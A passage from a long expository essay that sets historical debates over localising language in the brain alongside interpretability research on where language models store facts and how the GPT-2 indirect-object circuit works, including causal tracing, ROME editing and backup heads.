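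Lashley took these results as evidence for equipotentiality, the ability of intact parts of an area to stand in for lost ones. His second principle, mass action, was that performance of a complex function falls in proportion to the amount of damage within the area. Both principles apply only within an area. According to Levelt, Lashley accepted that the left side of the human brain has a region for language but thought that equipotentiality holds inside it.

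Lashley's experiment was much better than Flourens's because he measured both the damage and the performance. But it has the same weakness, because getting through a maze draws on many abilities and the error count combines them. Suppose that a rat relies on sight, touch, hearing and the feel of its own movements, that each of these depends on a different quarter of the cortex, and that losing any one adds 20 errors.

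| Cortex destroyed | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| any one quarter | 20 |
| any two quarters | 40 |
| any three quarters | 60 |

The psychologist Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that larger lesions deprive the rat of more of its senses. An investigator would then find that only the amount of damage matters, even though no part of the brain could do the work of another.

Lashley answered Hunter's objection by training blind rats in a maze and then removing their visual cortex. The rats did worse afterward, although they had no sight to lose, so the visual cortex must contribute something besides vision. This defeats the simplest version of the objection, but it does not establish equipotentiality, since the visual cortex might be the only area that makes that contribution. Large lesions can also reach structures underneath the cortex, including the hippocampus, which later researchers found to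 be important for learning routes.

Lashley's other results show clear localisation. Rats without a visual cortex could no longer tell visual patterns apart, and no other region took over. The results therefore depended largely on the task, because the cortex looked uniform when many abilities supported the task, while a specialised area showed up when the task depended on one of them.

### Holism between the wars

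Levelt writes that in the United States, Lashley's equipotentiality became the default assumption and an excuse for losing interest in where language functions are located. In 1936, Johannes Nielsen reviewed the evidence for localisation in a book he had to publish himself, and found that it confirmed "the old doctrines". In Germany, by contrast, Karl Kleist, Wernicke's last assistant, published a map of the brain in 1934 with six regions for language functions. He objected to the inference that, because the brain can adapt, the whole nervous system takes part in every act.

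Some of the ideas that Levelt counts as holistic fitted quite well with localised functions. Constantin von Monakow, in Zürich, otherwise believed in localisation, but he thought that a fresh injury can temporarily stop distant, undamaged parts of the brain from working, an effect he called diaschisis. This could also explain why a person might be mute for a few weeks after damage to Broca's area and then recover, and it means that symptoms in the first days are a poor guide to what the damaged tissue does.

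Max Isserlin, who treated wounded soldiers in Munich, made a similar point about lasting symptoms. Some people with Broca's aphasia speak in a telegraphic style, leaving out the small words. Isserlin thought they chose this style because full sentences had become too much effort and any native speaker knows how to write a telegram. One patient explained it as "Speaking no time - telegram style." If he was right, the missing grammar is the patient's way of coping with an injury, and a physician who looks for a centre of grammar at the site of the damage will be misled. Isserlin nevertheless thought that Head and the other iconoclasts had left the essentials of localisation untouched.

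Kurt Goldstein, a student of Wernicke's whose approach Head praised, looked for a general disorder behind each particular symptom. In 1920 he and Adhémar Gelb described a man who could write, speak and understand speech but could not read. They tested him at length and found that he also could not grasp or copy figures, had great difficulty recognising objects by touch, and could not recognise musical intervals. They proposed that he still had the separate sensations but could no longer combine them into a whole, and that this was why he could not read.

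The case shows that the most noticeable symptom may not be the main one. It cannot show that every such symptom has a general cause, which would require finding the same broad failure in other people who have lost only their reading. Goldstein localised more than his reputation suggests. Levelt points out that Goldstein placed the sounds of speech and the formation of words in definite regions, and was a holist only about the higher functions that Wernicke had also refused to localise.

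### Geschwind's patients

The Second World War left another large group of people with brain injuries. Alexander Luria in the Soviet Union, Ritchie Russell in Britain and Harold Goodglass in the United States treated and studied many of them, and largely returned to network theories like Wernicke's. Head had used studies of wounded soldiers to attack such theories a generation earlier, so the type of patient alone cannot explain the change.

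Norman Geschwind, a neurologist at the Boston Veterans Administration Hospital, made the most influential statement of the revived view. In *Disconnexion Syndromes in Animals and Man* (1965), he argued that many puzzling disorders come from cut connections between healthy areas. His main example was a man whom he and Edith Kaplan had studied in 1962. When the man held an object out of sight in his left hand, he named it wrongly, for example calling a screwdriver a rubber band. Yet he could draw the object afterwards with the same hand, or pick it out from a group.

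| Object held in | Naming it | Choosing or drawing it with the left hand | Choosing or drawing it with the right hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| left hand | fails | succeeds | fails |
| right hand | succeeds | fails | succeeds |

Each half of the brain receives touch from the opposite hand and controls that hand, and speech depends mainly on the left half. Geschwind inferred that the two halves could no longer tell each other what each had felt. A general loss of ability would not produce this pattern, because the man could speak and could recognise objects with either hand, and he failed only when information had to cross from one half to the other.

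The man also misdescribed what he was holding. Given a half-dollar, he said it was a cigarette lighter, and when asked whether it had corners, he said it did. Geschwind explained that the speaking half of the brain had no access to the sensation and was making up an answer. He therefore thought it was a mistake to ask whether "the patient" recognised the object, because one half of the brain recognised it and the other did not. Head and Goldstein both relied on what patients reported about their own difficulties, and this case undermines that method because such reports may be invented.

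Another patient could not read or name colours. He matched and sorted colours correctly, and passed a standard test for colour blindness. But when Geschwind and his colleague showed him a red chip, told him it was red, and asked for all the red ones, he included a set of green chips and called them a different shade of red. He could immediately separate the two colours when he compared them by eye. Geschwind thought the patient had silently named each chip and then sorted by the wrong name. A tester who scored only his response to the request for red chips would have reported a disorder of colour vision.

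Gelb and Goldstein's patient also could not read, but both explanations may be right because the two men may have had different disorders. Gelb and Goldstein's patient failed at copying figures and had trouble recognising objects by touch, which suggests a broad disorder. Geschwind's patient passed every test of colour vision that did not need words, which suggests a narrow one. The comparison is evidence only against the claim that the disorder is always broad.

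Geschwind also described a man with a tumour in the left parietal lobe who could not make a fist on request but could stand up, turn round twice and sit down again. He took up a boxer's position at once when asked, leading with the left, but when asked to punch, he looked at his fist in perplexity. Difficulty does not explain the failure, since he could carry out the longer command to stand, turn and sit. Geschwind suggested that commands for the whole body travel down a separate bundle of fibres from the temporal lobe.

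The explanation for the boxer is more speculative than the one for the man with the misnamed screwdriver. Some anatomists denied that the bundle existed, and Geschwind replied that they had not damaged the part of the temporal lobe where it begins. Freud's complaint that Lichtheim needed pathways nobody had found applies here too. There was also contrary evidence from Andrew Akelaitis, who in the 1940s examined people with epilepsy after surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, and found little wrong. Roger Sperry and his colleagues settled the matter in the 1960s with tests that presented the sight of a picture or the feel of an object to only one half of the brain. Such patients could not name what was presented only to the right half.

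### Conduction aphasia again

Geschwind also described the patients whom Freud had thought nobody would ever find. They spoke fluently and understood well but could not repeat what they heard. One, asked to repeat "president", answered, "I know who that is—Kennedy," and still could not say the word. Freud had suggested that patients with a cut link might repeat familiar words by understanding them first. Geschwind saw something like this detour in a man who, when asked to repeat his own surname, went through his brothers' first names and his own before he arrived at it.

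Numbers were easier to repeat. A patient turned "fifty-five per cent" into "fifty-five progum", and when he had to repeat "eleven plus eight" he said "eleven, eight" and then "nineteen". Geschwind doubted that numbers have their own pathway to speech. He thought it more likely that these patients reached the right answer through associations, as the man had reached his surname. He was sensible not to add a centre for numbers, as an investigator in Langdon's style would have done.

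The anatomical evidence was less clear than the symptoms. By 1908 Wernicke had conceded that autopsies did not confirm his pathway through the insula, though Goldstein continued to defend it. Geschwind followed Jerzy Konorski's 1961 work in favouring the arcuate fasciculus, the bundle of fibres that arches from Wernicke's area to Broca's. But he reported a case from 1936 in which the damage had not directly destroyed that bundle, and he accepted that Kleist had good evidence for a different mechanism. In Kleist's account, the injury destroys the left temporal speech area, and the right half of the brain takes over understanding but has no remaining route to Broca's area. One of Kleist's patients had lost so much of the left temporal lobe that he should have understood almost nothing.

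Several injuries can therefore produce the same disorder. Lichtheim's diagram described the functions well, since repetition can fail while speaking and understanding survive, but it was a poor map of where they are in the brain. Geschwind's preferred location has also become less secure, because some people were later found to be able to repeat although their arcuate fasciculus appears to be cut.

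Geschwind used conduction aphasia to show that Goldstein, a leading holist, had described the same disorder as Wernicke. Goldstein called it "central aphasia", defined it by poor repetition with fairly intact understanding, and said that it appears when the damage lies between the sensory and motor speech zones. In a 1964 essay on Goldstein, Geschwind had made the broader argument that the holists attacked the classical account in their general chapters and then located the aphasias in much the same places as it did. Head's table of sites supports him. The agreement is good evidence that the sites were roughly right, because the holists had no wish to confirm them, but it does not support the idea of stored word images, which Head and Goldstein had separate reasons to reject.

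### Specialised areas in a network

Neurologists and psychologists now generally agree that language depends on specialised areas that work together, mostly on the left side of the brain. Gregory Hickok and David Poeppel proposed an influential version of this view in 2007. In their model, one stream runs through both temporal lobes and links the sounds of speech to meaning. Another runs from the temporal lobe towards the frontal lobe, mainly on the left, and links sounds to the movements that produce them. These streams correspond fairly closely to two of Lichtheim's links, from A to B and from A to M, although each is now a set of regions rather than a line between two points.

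Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues use brain scans to locate the language areas separately in each person, because their exact position varies, and then test what else those areas respond to. Areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes respond strongly to sentences, whether people hear or read them, and much less to arithmetic or music. Both the frontal and the temporal areas are active when people understand sentences and when they produce them, which does not fit a frontal centre for speaking and a temporal centre for understanding. This is closer to the single language zone that Freud and the Dejerines described, but a large difference is that the areas Fedorenko's group finds have definite borders with their neighbours.

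Activity alone cannot show that these areas are necessary, but studies of aphasia support the same conclusion. Some people with severe aphasia can still solve arithmetic problems and reason about causes, which is hard to reconcile with Marie's claim that aphasia always involves a loss of intelligence. Researchers still disagree about what each part of the network does, including whether any part handles grammar but not word meanings.

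Head was therefore right to attack the idea of stores of word images and the practice of inferring a centre from a symptom. His denial of language centres is harder to assess, because he still accepted the specific places and objected only to calling them centres. Nobody has found a centre in the sense of a small area that does all the work of speaking or understanding, but scans and injuries both show that there are centres in the sense of areas specialised for language. The reaction against centres went furthest wrong in the United States, where many psychologists concluded from Lashley's experiments on rats that the location of a brain injury hardly mattered to its effect on language. Neither Head's patients nor Lashley's own work on vision supported that conclusion.

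## Facts traced to the middle layers of language models

A language model given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of" will usually continue with "Seattle". The model must store that fact somewhere in its weights. In 2021 and 2022, two groups of researchers thought they had found where such facts are stored. One group attributed each fact to a handful of neurons, and the other pointed to the MLP blocks of the middle layers. Both groups then altered those parts of the model and treated the resulting changes in its answers as evidence for the location.

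### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues studied BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks in text. It has 12 layers, with 3,072 neurons in each MLP block. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised one neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and added up how much this contributed to the probability of "Dublin". They kept the high-scoring neurons, then dropped any that did not recur across different wordings of the same fact.

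This filtering left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is partly a product of the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the filter until the average fell between two and five. But the neurons were fairly specific, since facts of different kinds, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 percent. Rewriting the weights through which these neurons act made the model give the intended new answer in 34 percent of cases, while the same change to random neurons never worked.

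These results show that the neurons contribute to the answer. But the fall was only 29 percent, so much of what the model needed must have been elsewhere.

### Causal tracing on one sentence

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching they called causal tracing, which runs the same sentence three times. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) later traced the Space Needle sentence in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and their figures illustrate the method.

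| Run | What the researcher does | Probability of "Seattle" |
|---|---|---|
| clean | runs the sentence and saves every internal state | 0.923 |
| corrupted | adds random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" | 0.001 |
| restored | adds the same noise, but copies back one saved state | depends on the state |

The noise hides the subject, so the model no longer has anything to base "Seattle" on. The researcher then repeats the third run for every token and every layer, and measures how much of the lost probability each saved state brings back:

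tracing effect = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A state that brought the probability up to 0.462 would have an effect of one half. Researchers usually restore the states of several neighbouring layers together, ten in this example, so the method can't identify a single layer very precisely.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. As they expected, restoration worked well in the last layers, just before the answer. It also worked in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which they had not expected. This token is the first point at which the model has read the whole name. (In the example it is "le", because GPT-J splits "Needle" in two.) Restoring the state at this token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what the MLP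 blocks had added recovered up to 6.6, and restoring what attention had added recovered 1.6.

As with any denoising, a large effect at one layer may come from work done in earlier ones. Meng and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by restoring an early state while holding the later MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted values. The early state then lost its effect, which did not happen when they held the attention blocks fixed instead. The middle MLP blocks therefore seem to do something necessary between reading the name and producing the answer.

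From this they proposed that each middle MLP block takes in a representation of the subject and outputs stored properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

Dai and colleagues had found their neurons near the top of the model, while Meng and colleagues found their blocks in the middle. The two groups used different kinds of model and also examined different positions in the text. Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where the model produces the answer.

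### Editing as confirmation

To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second set of weights in an MLP block, W, as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key k is the pattern of activations that the block produces at the end of "Space Needle". The researcher searches for an output v that would make the model say "Paris", then changes the weights to

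W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ

where u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀk is exactly 1 and uᵀ times the key of most other subjects is small. For the Space Needle the block now puts out v, and for other subjects it puts out nearly what it did before.

In tests on thousands of invented facts, the edits made the new answer more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96 percent of rewordings. After an edit that gave the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at each layer and token. On average, it carried over to new wordings best when made at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the effect measured by tracing had also peaked. They concluded that they had an understanding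 "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*."

This looked like strong confirmation because two quite different procedures had picked out the same region. One changed activations for a single run, and the other changed the weights permanently. If tracing finds where a fact lies, a fact that traces to layer 6 should be easier to edit at layer 6 than one that traces to layer 18. But both results were averages over many facts, so they can't show whether this is true.

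### The test by Hase and colleagues

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and found that many were located outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing. Tracing effects peaked in the first three layers for some facts and around layers 16 to 20 for others. They then edited each fact at nine layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, the default for the ROME editing method, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, tracing effects and editing success were almost unrelated.

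They also used regression to ask how much of the variation in ROME's success each kind of information could explain.

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| tracing effect at the edited layer | 1.6% |
| which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| both | 94.8% |

The last two rows are less dramatic than they look, because ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the final one. Most of the variation was therefore probably between the final layer and the rest, which left little for the tracing results to explain.

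Their wider set of tests suffers less from this weakness. Besides ROME, they used a related method that spreads the change over several layers, and ordinary retraining restricted to either one layer or five. As well as inserting a false answer, they tried erasing the fact, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it had given under noise, and making it give the right answer to a noised prompt. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to that. The link was clearest when the model was made to give the right answer to a noised prompt, which is almost the same set-up as tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL and on a second collection of facts.

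Tracing may fail to find facts, or editing may be a poor test of where they are. Hase and colleagues prefer the second explanation. They think tracing measures where the model carries information about a fact as it runs, which need not be the best place to change it. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average. Under either explanation, the successful edits of 2022 lose most of their value as evidence of where facts are stored.

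### How an edit works in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a stored fact without changing it: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is possible because all the layers add to the same running total. Suppose that layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 3 to the score for "Seattle". If an edit makes layer 15 add 12 to the score for "Paris" whenever the subject is the Space Needle, the model will answer "Paris", even though the three earlier layers still add 9 to the score for "Seattle".

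Nothing in ROME's procedure requires the old fact to have been in the edited block. The formula works whatever the block used to output for the Space Needle, and v is found by searching for any output that makes the whole model answer "Paris". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) adds that such an edit may work by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

Hase and colleagues were not sure of their explanation, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a model. Meng and colleagues had cited a study that found the opposite, that swapping layers changes little. But the conjecture that any middle block could hold any fact already implied that editing a fact at one of them would give little evidence of where it was originally stored.

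Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a different behaviour, truthfulness. Earlier work had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as encoding it. When Wang and Veitch adjusted these heads with the original method, the model's answers improved much more than when they adjusted 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm the location. But when they used training to find the best adjustment for each set, the random heads often did just as well, so the first comparison had shown only that the original method suited the chosen heads. They also adjusted 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them were each enough to match retraining across all the heads.

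### Grammar neurons and one-way facts

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call the idea that MLP weights store facts "at best, an oversimplification". They applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar and found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "several", less likely. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which is not a plural word but tends to appear before plural nouns. Although the probabilities shifted, suppressing the neurons reversed the model's choice between singular and plural in at most 5.2 percent of cases.

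Grammar can be localised as well as facts, but this is not an objection in itself, since both might have places in the model. The small number of reversed choices is a better objection, because it means that the neurons influence the answer but the rest of the model mostly determines it.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a more damaging replication. For 20 prompts on unrelated facts, the method kept selecting the same neurons in one layer, including eight that it selected for at least 16 of the prompts. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. These neurons were apparently pushing the model towards common function words, so they strongly influenced the answer without containing it. Twenty prompts is a small sample, and Dai and colleagues had found that different kinds of fact shared hardly any neurons, so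 this may not be true of all knowledge neurons.

Niu and colleagues also tested what ROME's edits change. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still described Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with Ottawa. After an edit that made it refer people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still referred people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. Meng and colleagues had already said that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately and that each needs its own edit, which would explain the first failure but not the second. Niu and colleagues conclude that ROME changes associations between particular words, and that this is not enough to count as knowledge. Whether or not these associations count as knowledge, they could still be stored in a particular location.

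### A better way of choosing the layers

Niu and colleagues rejected Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a model may not help anyone change it. They thought researchers should keep looking for mechanisms and study the whole process, including attention. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, give the best experimental support for this view. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, and found that edits based on it often did no better than retraining the entire model. They blame its scoring of components by their effect on the final answer, which favours the parts that put a fact into words over the parts that look it up.

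Guo and colleagues therefore searched for the lookup directly, using athletes and their sports. They trained a simple classifier to read the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They treated the layers where the classifier's accuracy rose fastest as the ones where the model retrieves the sport, and retrained only the MLP blocks in those layers to give a different sport.

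When they switched to multiple-choice questions, only these edits carried over to any meaningful extent. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes to see whether the models would recover the sports of the other half. As much as 63 percent of the supposedly forgotten answers returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. The classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited by tracing, as one would expect if those edits had overridden the fact without removing it.

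These tests are better evidence of location than a changed answer, because they check whether the old fact is still there. But the retraining test was informative for only one of the tasks. When the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf, for example, most choices of layer did about equally well. The result also supports only a range of layers, and doesn't show that a particular fact is in a particular layer.

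### Evidence from 2026

Later work supports the broad region that Meng and colleagues identified. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used tracing, disabling and a third method on models that fill in text differently from GPT, and all three pointed to the early and middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject. Claims about single layers have less support. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording.

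Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a model needs to recall a fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let a few layers process Merkel's name and gave the layers in between the activations for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the layers in between were unnecessary. Across 2,000 facts in each of two 8-billion-parameter models, recall took several layers, often with gaps between them. In about 80 percent of cases, they also found a second set of layers, usually deeper in the model, that could produce the same answer.

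So most of these facts are not located in only one set of layers. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes any step that recall depends on, whether or not the fact is stored there. They don't know whether a model ever uses the second set of layers without interference, and that set may be a leftover from training.

Researchers still use causal tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it to pick six neighbouring layers in each of six models, though it acknowledges that the weights there "do not store facts in isolation". *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses its trace to choose layers 3 to 10 of a small Google model, but also compares eight possible ranges by making the same 1,000 edits in each. That comparison is the sensible precaution after the work of Hase and colleagues, and it would work just as well without the trace.

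The strongest recent claim for a precise location concerns people and places rather than facts about them. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one name, whatever the prompt asks about it. They found one for Barack Obama in an early layer, and it also responded to most misspellings of his name. Multiplying its activation by −3 cut the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 and left its recall about Donald Trump almost unchanged. They tested 200 neurons, one for each name, and 131 had a similarly selective effect.

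Reversing a neuron's activation is a harsher intervention than removing it, because it pushes the model away from Obama as well as removing the neuron's normal signal. Switching a neuron on is a more persuasive test. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X" and switched on the matching neuron at that position. The right answer then appeared among the model's top five in 63 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent when they switched on the neuron for someone else. They ran this test only on neurons that had passed the first test and on questions the model could already answer, and they chose the strength of the signal separately for each name.

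This can be true even if recall takes several layers. All the later layers still run when the Obama neuron is switched on, so the neuron may only identify the person, while later layers supply his wife's name or his birthplace. It is less clear whether both findings hold in one model. Yona and colleagues saw weaker effects in the other six models they tried, including versions of the two that Hochman and colleagues studied.

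## The circuit that picks the right name to end a sentence

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". To complete it, a language model only has to choose between two names in the text, whereas to finish "The Space Needle is in the city of" it has to supply a fact from its weights. Researchers call choosing the right name the indirect-object task, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small performs the task and reported a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The task has since become the most widely used one for testing circuit-finding methods, so later researchers have examined this circuit unusually closely.

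Wang and colleagues measured performance by the score gap, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the gap averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 percent.

### How the heads choose "Mary"

The circuit uses seven classes of attention heads to find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

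| Class | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| previous-token | 2 | record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| duplicate-token | 3 | look back from the second "John" to the first and signal a repetition |
| induction | 4 | give a similar signal by finding the record at "went" |
| inhibition | 4 | carry the signal to the last word, "to", and steer the name movers away from "John" |
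| name-mover | 3 | read "Mary" and raise its score |
| negative name-mover | 2 | lower the score of the name they read |
| backup name-mover | 8 | take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the answer. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but let the change reach only one destination, such as the final scores. This method, called path patching, separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. Three heads in the late layers had the largest direct effects in favour of the right name. The researchers then looked for the heads that acted on those three, and repeated this step back towards the input.

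They also tested whether the heads do the jobs in the table. When they passed a name through the weights of a name-mover head, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They tested the inhibition heads by replacing their activity with activity from altered sentences. Activity from a sentence with the first two names swapped changed the score gap from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Activity from a sentence with different names in the same places lowered the gap only to 2.45. The signal therefore depends more on where the repeated name first appeared than on which name it was.

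If the model rules out a name because it occurs twice, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by also repeating the right name, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23 percent of these passages, compared with 0.7 percent of the ordinary sentences. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. Like Lichtheim's prediction of patients who repeat without understanding, this result supports the account of the model's steps more than the account of where they happen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

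### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads and replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The score gap was still 87 percent of its normal size. But they left all the MLP blocks working, and the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer. The heads are therefore sufficient only when the MLP blocks are working, just as part A of the three-part system is sufficient only when C supplies it.

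To test whether the circuit was complete, the researchers used the stricter test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the two score gaps. The gaps stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that made the gaps differ by as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the whole model's score gap with no heads removed. Some of the computation must therefore happen outside the circuit's 26 heads.

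A head passed the minimality test if it mattered after some chosen group of other heads was removed. All 26 heads passed, but some changed the score gap by only about 1 percent of its normal value.

A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was more faithful than the full circuit, coming within 0.1 of the whole model's score gap. But it did much worse than the full circuit when the researchers removed heads by class, so they would have chosen the less complete circuit if they had judged by faithfulness alone.

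### Backup heads

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. To their surprise, the score gap fell by only 5 percent. Heads that had contributed little now produced most of the gap, while one of the two negative heads reduced it less than before and the other began to widen it. The researchers labelled eight of the newly important heads as backups, although only four of these normally behave like name movers, and one usually copies the wrong name. An investigator relying on ablation would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

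Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and ablated the attention heads of one layer at a time, replacing their activity with activity from other prompts. In one example, when they ablated layer 18, the attention heads in layer 20 contributed much more than usual.

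Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later parts restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Some of this recovery came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the model's highest-scoring answer and lowered it less once that score had fallen, rather than from other parts replacing what was lost. The weights stayed the same, so the model had not relearned anything.

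A made-up example shows how this misleads an investigator. Suppose that four groups of parts add the following amounts to the score gap.

| | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Name movers ablated, other parts held at normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup heads | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Negative heads | −1.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score gap | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

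Ordinary ablation of the name movers lowers the score gap by 0.9, although they normally contribute 3.0. The other parts make up the remaining 2.1, or 70 percent of that contribution, because the backup heads add 1.2 more and the negative heads subtract 0.9 less. Holding the other parts at their normal activity, as in the last column, makes the gap fall by the full 3.0.

Ablating the backup heads alone would cause a fall of 0.2, so the two separate ablations suggest a combined fall of 1.1. But ablating both groups together would cause a fall of 2.3. The fall of 0.9 correctly measures what the model loses without its name movers, but it is a poor measure of what they do in the intact model, because a part can do most of a job without being necessary for it.

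### Circuits that change with the wording

Wang and colleagues averaged their results over 15 sentence patterns, with the two names in either order. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traced a separate circuit for each sentence. Its method follows the signals that cause a head to read from one word instead of another, and needs only a single run and no patching.

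In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. One name-mover head, numbered 9.9, supplied the answer in both groups but received different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 responded to that mark. When the right name comes first, this mark cannot identify it, and the head relied instead on more general cues about parallel phrases. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive. In Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, the circuits grouped by wording more than by name order.

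Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They varied the name task, for example by adding a third person or altering the syntax, and compared seven pairs of versions in each of three models. Both circuits worked on the other version in only 3 of the 21 comparisons, one did in 14, and neither did in 4. None of the 3 comparisons where both worked were in GPT-2 small.

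They also showed why a single faithful circuit can hide such differences. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box, and extracted one circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as the scores of circuits found for each task separately. Yet those separate circuits failed on each other's task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. The mixed circuit had combined parts of both, which could not be seen from its faithfulness scores.

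*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence patterns triggered different circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. It concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible patterns is unlimited. That may be too pessimistic about larger models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models with 7 and 12 billion weights that rate sentences on a scale. In one comparison, the circuits before and after rewording the instruction shared 75 percent of their connections. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared only 65 to 70 percent, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than chance would.

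### One mechanism or several

Even with the wording fixed, researchers can find very different circuits for the name task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used training to select a set of connections in GPT-2 that could do the task with all other connections set to zero. They then trained a second selection with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500, and shared only 96. Each produced the right name every time. They conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, whereas backup heads become important only after damage.

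Their own figures cast doubt on this. Removing the first selection leaves 93 percent of the second in place, along with the rest of the model. If the two were independent routes, the model should still have been able to do the task, as the three-part system can after losing A. Instead it chose the right name only 46 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The 96 shared connections might be the essential ones, but then the two circuits are less distinct than they look. The search also favored selections whose removal made the model fail. The result shows that many selections can do the task when everything else is switched off, but not that the intact model uses several at once.

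Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that circuits with different connections can be versions of the same mechanism. They used a simpler task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and must answer D. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were, with four conditions at different levels of frequency and a fifth that mixed them. They extracted three circuits for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

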